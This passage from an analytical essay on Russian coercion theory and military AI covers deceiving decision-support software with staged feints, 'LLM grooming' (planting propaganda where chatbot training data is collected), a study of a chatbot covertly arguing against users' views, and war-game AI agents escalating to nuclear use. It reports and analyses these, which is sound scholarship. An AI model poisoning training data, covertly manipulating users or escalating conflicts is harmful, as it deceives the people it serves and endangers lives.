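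In the illustration, the outcome depends on whether the program treats the radio traffic and the bridging equipment as related evidence. If it recognises that both could belong to one staged display, it may count them as a single sign, in which case the estimate stops at 67 per cent and the brigade stays in the centre. If it treats them as independent, the estimate reaches 80 per cent. Good software could make deception harder, because it can compare data from more sensors than a human staff can and check the pattern against every earlier feint. The attacker would have to fake more signals and keep them consistent.

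A program that also recommends the move has a different weakness. One commander may hesitate at 80 per cent where another would act at 70, but a program with a fixed 75 per cent rule gives the same advice every time. An attacker could stage several small feints, watch when the reserve moves and work out the rule. If every headquarters used the same program, what he learned at one would work against the others. An officer could guard against this by asking what the enemy would want the program to recommend, but that takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for automating the decision.

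Adamsky does not mention AI in his account of informational struggle, so these are inferences from the theory he describes. They are based on a part of that theory he documents well. The Soviet plan to disrupt an army's decisions, the tradition of maskirovka and the broad definition of cybernetics all concern how an opponent turns information into action.

### Persuasive content at scale

Using AI to mass-produce propaganda is a different task, because a propagandist addresses millions of people, knows little about most of them and relies on volume. The deceiver in the illustration needed only two signals to get one decision from one commander.

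Adamsky's account gives weaker support for this second use of AI. He includes whole populations among the targets, and the attacker hopes that people will lose faith in their government and stop resisting, or even take the attacker's side. But this is only an aim, and he gives no reason to think that a larger quantity of persuasive text would achieve it.

Russian activists talk about AI largely as a way to produce and spread more material. Wallner and colleagues searched public channels, many of them on Telegram, for discussion of AI by state-linked media, hackers and supporters of the mercenary group Wagner. One channel was recruiting people who could control image generators well enough not to "rely on luck". The hacker group NoName057(16) presented AI as a way to multiply the effect of its disinformation and website attacks. In the Doppelgänger campaign, Russian operators had already used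 AI-generated articles that imitated Western news outlets.

The same channels contain many complaints. Wagner supporters wrote that crude AI-generated pictures and videos damaged the credibility of better operations, and that some campaigns were run only so that someone could report success to a superior. Users found Russian chatbots evasive and often preferred American ones, despite fears that US intelligence was watching. These complaints come from activists and mid-level operators, and public channels reveal little about what senior intelligence officers plan. They are still consistent with Baev's description of current Russian practice as a "cacophony of disinformation".

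Wallner and colleagues also report a technique, "LLM grooming", that combines producing content with deceiving a system. Propagandists plant material where AI developers are likely to collect training data, hoping to bias chatbots' later answers. If this works, the propaganda reaches people through a tool they consult for their own purposes, which is close to Lefebvre's idea of supplying the grounds for a decision. The researchers establish that Russian actors are exploring the method, but do not measure how far it has changed any chatbot's answers.

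### How much influence works

The Institute for the Study of War considers cognitive warfare central to how Russia fights and governs. It argues that Moscow relies on it heavily, even too heavily, because Russia's goals exceed its military means. The Kremlin mainly wants its opponents to do nothing. For that, it only has to convince Western governments that resistance is futile, unwise or too difficult, which the Institute points out is much easier than convincing them that Russia is right.

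The Institute also records failures. After Russia left the Black Sea grain agreement in July 2023, it struck Ukrainian ports to scare off merchant ships, hoping for the effect of a blockade without mounting one. Ukrainian drone and missile attacks on the Black Sea Fleet defeated the attempt.

The Institute shows convincingly that Russia invests a great deal in influence, but much less clearly how often that influence changed a decision. It credits a Russian campaign with convincing Germany to build the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline, although German governments and companies had their own commercial reasons to want Russian gas. Inaction is especially hard to trace to a campaign, because a government afraid of nuclear war may hold back without prompting from Moscow.

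Counts of incidents have the same limitation, because they measure how much a campaign produces, not whether people believe it. Kohanets reports in *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations with AI, New Report Shows* that the European Union's diplomatic service recorded 540 cases of foreign information manipulation in 2025, involving about 10,500 social media channels and websites.

Experiments that measure the effect on opinion directly show that AI can be very persuasive in open conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Over nearly 20,000 conversations, the models moved people's views about five points further than the human experts did. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites that result but finds no evidence of comparable effects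 outside research settings.

Influence campaigns usually hide their purpose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that did the same in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

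Secrecy may not explain the whole difference, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open conversation was devoted to it. A real covert campaign would also have to wait. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. Their result weakens the claim that hidden chatbots can persuade people en masse, but it has less bearing on the Institute's claim about inaction, because making people doubt that resistance is worthwhile may be easier than reversing their opinion of a policy.

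## Coercion, escalation and strategic stability

In Russian theory, conventional and nuclear forces back up informational pressure, so Moscow does not depend on persuasion alone. Adamsky calls this combination cross-domain coercion. In the abstract of an article on it, he describes the three tools as "one integrated mechanism" and warns of its destabilising effects.

### From pressure to force

Suppose Russia wants a neighbouring country to refuse a foreign missile base. In peacetime, hackers break into ministry networks, broadcasters warn that the base will make the country a target, and diplomats hint at better relations if the government reconsiders. These measures also improve Russia's position in case of war. If the government goes ahead anyway, Russia holds a large exercise near the border and flies armed aircraft along it. If that fails too, it might fire a few precision missiles at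 the building site or a power station. According to Adamsky, Russian theorists see such selective strikes as a last warning before limited nuclear use, and call the idea "pre-nuclear deterrence".

The nuclear arsenal influences events long before that point. Ifri describes the whole campaign as operating under the arsenal's "aegis". The neighbour's allies have to consider where a confrontation with a nuclear power might end before they respond even to a cyberattack, and their caution gives Russia more freedom to use its lesser tools.

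Russian theorists developed these ideas in roughly the reverse order. In the 1990s they wrote mainly about nuclear threats, because Russia's conventional forces were so weak. Rearmament, especially after the 2008 war with Georgia, gave Russia precision weapons that they could include in their theories. From about 2014 they combined nuclear threats, precision weapons and informational tools in a single theory.

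Adamsky groups the measures by domain, but Kofman follows the Russian division by phase and type of conflict. During long-term competition, they are meant to contain or restrain an opponent. In a crisis they become demonstrative, and when an attack seems imminent they become preventive and more forceful. In wartime, Russia would use limited force to control escalation or end the fighting. Kofman suggests that "integrated coercion" would be an equally suitable term. An analyst thinking in domains would watch for a move from cyberattacks to missiles, while one thinking in phases would ask whether Moscow believes peacetime is over, since the same cyberattack could be routine competition or preparation for war.

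### Knowing when to stop

Adamsky coined two further terms for how coercion works over time. One is "cumulative coercion", which Massicot quotes him as defining as "constant but relatively low-intensity engagement with the adversary". This builds a general "deterring potential" that Russia can later use for a particular purpose. Massicot suggests that the suspicious fires across Europe in 2023 and 2024 could be an example, if investigators eventually connect them to the Russian state. A series of such fires may lead officials to expect worse if they cross Moscow, even though a single warehouse fire doesn't change any government's policy.

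The "culminating point of coercion" is the point after which more pressure works against the coercer, provoking resistance instead of compliance. Adamsky adapts the idea from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who argued that an attacking army reaches a moment of greatest advantage and risks defeat if it pushes on. Rakov points out that Russia's election interference, cyberattacks and threats brought painful sanctions, and that the invasion of Ukraine, meant to keep NATO at a distance, led Finland and Sweden to join the alliance, which doubled the length of Russia's border with it.

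These two ideas conflict, because every hostile act adds to Russia's reputation but also brings it closer to the point where the target stops giving way. Rakov reports that the Russian side justifies the downsides by the long-term gain in reputation, and cites Russia's place just behind China among the threats listed by the Trump and Biden administrations. By that standard almost any reaction counts as a success, because a frightened opponent proves that the threats were noticed, whether it yields or rearms.

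Roberts objects that neither Adamsky nor the Russian experts he studies can say in advance where the culminating point lies, so the idea gives the Kremlin little guidance. Adamsky expects the experts to develop an applied theory that reduces the risk of crossing it. Roberts considers this a gamble where nuclear weapons are concerned, unless Russia always stops well short. Adamsky also argues that Russia has repeatedly applied too little or too much pressure since 2014. This explanation has a similar weakness, because without an independent measure of the right amount, any failure can be attributed to one or the other.

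Adamsky blames the Kremlin's poor ability to learn how opponents interpret its signals, but he considers the problem universal. Rakov applies the same reasoning to Israel before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Israel expected its limited strikes on Iran and Iran's allies to show resolve, but Iran and its allies concluded that Israel feared a large war. According to Adamsky, the Israelis had tried to develop procedures for identifying the culminating point. The comparison makes the concept of a culminating point more useful outside Russia, but it weakens the case that Russian culture explains Russian failures.

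### How a warning could start a war

Put together, Adamsky's warnings about escalation form an argument with three premises:

1. **Russia signals by acting.** Adamsky writes that Russian deterrence consists less of verbal threats than of concrete engagement with the opponent, which Russian experts consider necessary for coercion to work at all.
2. **The West reads such action as the start of war.** Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites Adamsky for the point that treating deterrence as over once force begins is a Western habit.
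3. **Each side misjudges the other's limits.** Adamsky thinks the Kremlin fears political subversion so much that it might answer it, real or imagined, with conventional or even nuclear force. Western officials would probably dismiss a warning to that effect as propaganda or bluff. Russian strategists, for their part, regard their own moves as defensive and may not see how aggressive they look.

If all three hold, Russia could carry out a limited strike as a warning, the West could respond as if war had begun, and Moscow could mistake that response for unprovoked aggression, leading to a war that neither side wanted.

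The first premise is the best supported, by both Russian writing and Russian conduct. The second is too broad. Massicot describes aggressive Russian manoeuvres against American MQ-9 surveillance drones, which Washington did not treat as the start of a war. Western theory also covers limited force, under the concept of compellence.

Adamsky's best evidence for the third premise is the ultimatum of December 2021, in which Russia demanded changes to European security arrangements. As Rakov reports, Adamsky suggests that Putin hoped to frighten Western governments into negotiating and did not want a war, certainly not the one that followed. After a decade of Russian threats, those governments took the ultimatum as an attempt to justify a war. If Adamsky is right about Putin's intentions, they seriously misunderstood it, but their interpretation was still a good guide to what followed, since Russia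 invaded about two months later.

Misunderstanding doesn't always lead to escalation. Kofman notes that Russia and the West both tried to limit the war geographically, although by 2024 Russian sabotage in Europe had made that claim harder to defend. Roberts finds that attempts at nuclear coercion usually fizzle out, and that the danger is lower when only one side is raising the nuclear stakes than when both are, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

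### What the threats achieved in Ukraine

In announcing one of Adamsky's talks, the Harriman Institute said Russia entered the war with a coherent but "far from perfect" theory of coercion. A reviewer in The Naval Review thinks Russia's threats before the invasion failed because they were not credible. This seems to contradict Adamsky's account, in which Western governments took the threats seriously enough to expect war.

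The two explanations are compatible if we distinguish a threat from the promise that goes with it. Lonergan, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, notes that for coercion to work, the target must believe both that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will prevent it. In early 2022, many Western officials believed that Russia would attack, but they had much less reason to believe that concessions would stop it.

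In his January 2024 talk, Adamsky said Russia had set out to keep other countries from intervening directly, paralyse NATO in the region and make Kyiv surrender. He called the results mixed. Russia did best at preventing direct intervention, since no NATO member had openly sent troops to fight, but Kyiv had not surrendered.

Kofman's verdict on the threats to the West is also mixed. Western governments were slow to supply weapons, often sent too few, and restricted their use, so one could call the threats highly effective. But the same governments kept crossing lines that Moscow had seemed to draw, and each crossing made the next threat less believable. Because Western help was decisive in keeping Ukraine in the war, Kofman leans towards calling Russian coercion a partial success at best. He also suspects that some governments used the fear of escalation as an excuse not to do things they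 already did not want to do. Roberts points out that even failed coercion can be useful, because delayed deliveries give Russian troops more time, whether or not they manage to exploit it.

Russia's nuclear threats went much further than its nuclear preparations. By 2024, Roberts writes, Russia had taken only the first, administrative step in raising its alert level, and there was no evidence that it had fitted real warheads to missiles. She finds only one known case in which Russian military leaders reportedly considered using a nuclear weapon, to prevent the collapse of their lines. According to media reports based on intelligence, Russia prepared a cover story that Ukraine had set off a radioactive "dirty bomb". American intelligence intercepted communications about the plan, giving Washington a chance to counter it, and the Russian front stabilised.

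In the same talk, Adamsky described two later developments. Russian commanders were discussing a single organisation to coordinate nuclear deterrence across all the commands. He also described a trend he found troubling, in which Russian media and public debate increasingly treated nuclear use, even a first strike, as acceptable. This rhetoric may make Russian threats more credible abroad, but it could also make it harder for the Kremlin to back down publicly. It is weaker evidence of what the leadership intends, because many who called for nuclear use were complaining that the government had not gone far enough.

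The war also suggests why coercing a non-nuclear near-equal has become a Russian priority, as Adamsky found in 2025. Russian theorists of the 1990s had aimed their nuclear threats at NATO, which they hoped would care too little about a regional war to risk a nuclear strike. Because Ukraine was fighting for its survival, it kept fighting despite the threats, which had more effect on its suppliers.

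A better theory might do little to change what Russia does. Baev, who considers Russian coercion cruder than before the war, thinks this makes the danger harder to manage, because Western governments must call Putin's bluffs without provoking him to use a nuclear weapon. Massicot points to *bardak*, the general disorder in which Russian forces waste resources but still manage to fight. Such a force does some things that nobody in Moscow chose, so foreign governments have to work out which of its actions are meant to convey a message.

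### AI in nuclear command

Adamsky has not devoted a study to AI, but in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) uses his work to consider how AI might affect deterrence. She argues that AI will amplify the differences between Russian and Western ideas of deterrence because the people who build and use AI systems bring their own assumptions to them.

Her main concern is inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts on purpose but does not expect the other to see the action as escalatory. She distinguishes this from accidental escalation, which begins with something like a technical fault, and from deliberate escalation. Inadvertent escalation can happen even when the software works as designed. A warning system built on the Western idea of deterrence might classify a Russian deployment as preparation for an attack when Moscow meant it as restraint. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy is also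 meant to keep opponents uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation, which would make Russian intentions harder for a program to estimate.

Zatsepina presents this as a conceptual argument and makes no claim about what Russia has installed. She acknowledges that AI could help by analysing a crisis more accurately or by training leaders in simulations, but doubts that rival powers trust each other enough to benefit. Some of these benefits may not require trust, however. A government could build a system that shows both the Russian and the Western interpretation of a deployment to an analyst who, under pressure, might otherwise consider only one. Zatsepina also cites a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents playing war games tended to escalate, in some cases to nuclear use. The experiment used a much earlier generation of models, so the result is a poor guide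 to current ones.

Lonergan expects AI's effects to vary. Better information about an opponent's forces and intentions would help deterrence. Autonomy could make a threat more credible, since an opponent who doubts that a leader would retaliate may still believe that a machine would. But it could also make restraint less believable, because the opponent may fear that nobody can stop the machine. Secrecy adds to the problem, because a state cannot easily demonstrate a capability it wants to hide.

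Russian authors mostly write about AI as an aid to the people who make nuclear decisions. Zatsepina quotes experts at a Russian defence ministry research centre who argued in 2021 that AI should analyse the military and political situation, but that officials should keep the final decision. Shakirov's bibliography for the European Leadership Network, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), finds that military writers concentrate on technical problems and international relations scholars on diplomatic ones, and that the two groups seldom overlap. Shakirov quotes a passage in which radars and command posts detected a missile launch, and personnel then analysed the missile's flight before deciding whether the warning was valid.

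Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, worries that officers may keep this formal role while losing the ability to judge for themselves. If everything they know about an attack comes from a machine, they can approve or reject its conclusion but have nothing else on which to base their own. He says a human always remains part of the chain in Perimeter, the Soviet-built "Dead Hand" system for ordering retaliation. But he also says full automation is technically feasible and could be considered again if relations between the nuclear powers deteriorated quickly.

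Stefanovich nevertheless thinks AI could strengthen strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear powers have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. He reports that the Russian foreign ministry bases stability on the assured ability to retaliate, so AI that helps Russian missiles survive an attack and get past defences would contribute to it. But Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to find submerged missile submarines could undermine a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. The European Leadership Network reports that Russian writers similarly fear AI-enabled drones, because an opponent could use them against nuclear forces or command posts without using a nuclear weapon.

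Russian experts also disagree about what would happen after a first nuclear strike. Stefanovich writes that Russian nuclear weapons are not intended for limited use. Yet Roberts describes a 2021 study by four former senior Russian officials in which a provocative incident leads to a demonstration strike on an uninhabited area, and then to nuclear use in a regional war. The officials doubted that the fighting would stay regional. Russian texts used to train a Western program would contain support for both positions.

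### An illustration with one drone

In this invented scenario, Russia launches an autonomous drone at a railway depot in western Ukraine. The drone, which has no radio link, crosses into Poland and hits a depot where weapons are waiting for shipment, killing three soldiers. The Russian government says it was an accident. Jamming may have sent the drone off course, and its software may have mistaken one depot for the other. A Russian commander may also have set the Polish depot as the target to warn NATO.

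NATO analysts initially think a deliberate strike and an accident are equally likely. If the drone were remotely operated, they might have intercepted its operator's commands. If commands steering it towards the depot were nine times as likely in a deliberate strike as in an accident, intercepting them would raise the probability of a deliberate strike from 50 to 90 per cent. This drone receives no commands they could intercept, and Moscow's denial adds little evidence. If Russia would claim an accident after 90 per cent of real accidents and 80 per cent of deliberate strikes, the denial lowers the probability of a deliberate strike only from 50 to 47 per cent.

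NATO has to decide whether to retaliate, and it can go wrong either way:

| NATO's choice | If the strike was deliberate | If it was an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliates | Moscow learns that it went too far | Moscow sees an unprovoked attack |
| Holds back | Moscow may conclude that NATO tolerates limited strikes | The crisis can pass |

The scenario mainly strengthens the premise that each side misjudges the other's limits. If the strike was an accident, Russian leaders may not know what happened, especially if a local unit had changed the software. If NATO then retaliates, they see an attack with no cause they recognise, and may take it for the kind of provocative incident that precedes a nuclear demonstration in the 2021 study. The accident would then have turned into inadvertent escalation.

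An analyst who has learned from Adamsky's work that Russia signals by acting may be more likely to mistake an accident for a message. If a navigation error led to a strike on a weapons depot, for example, the analyst might see it as a warning. Autonomy also makes action a less reliable way for Russia to signal, because a deliberate warning can look like an accident. A commander who wants NATO to understand a strike therefore has to explain it in words.

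With more time, investigators could recover the drone's computer and look for the programmed target, much as Ukrainian specialists took apart the V2U. Stefanovich calls for additions to international conventions and bilateral agreements on preventing incidents between different countries' autonomous systems. Such an agreement could require each side to keep launch records and share them after an unexplained strike, but NATO would still have to decide whether to believe Russia's records.
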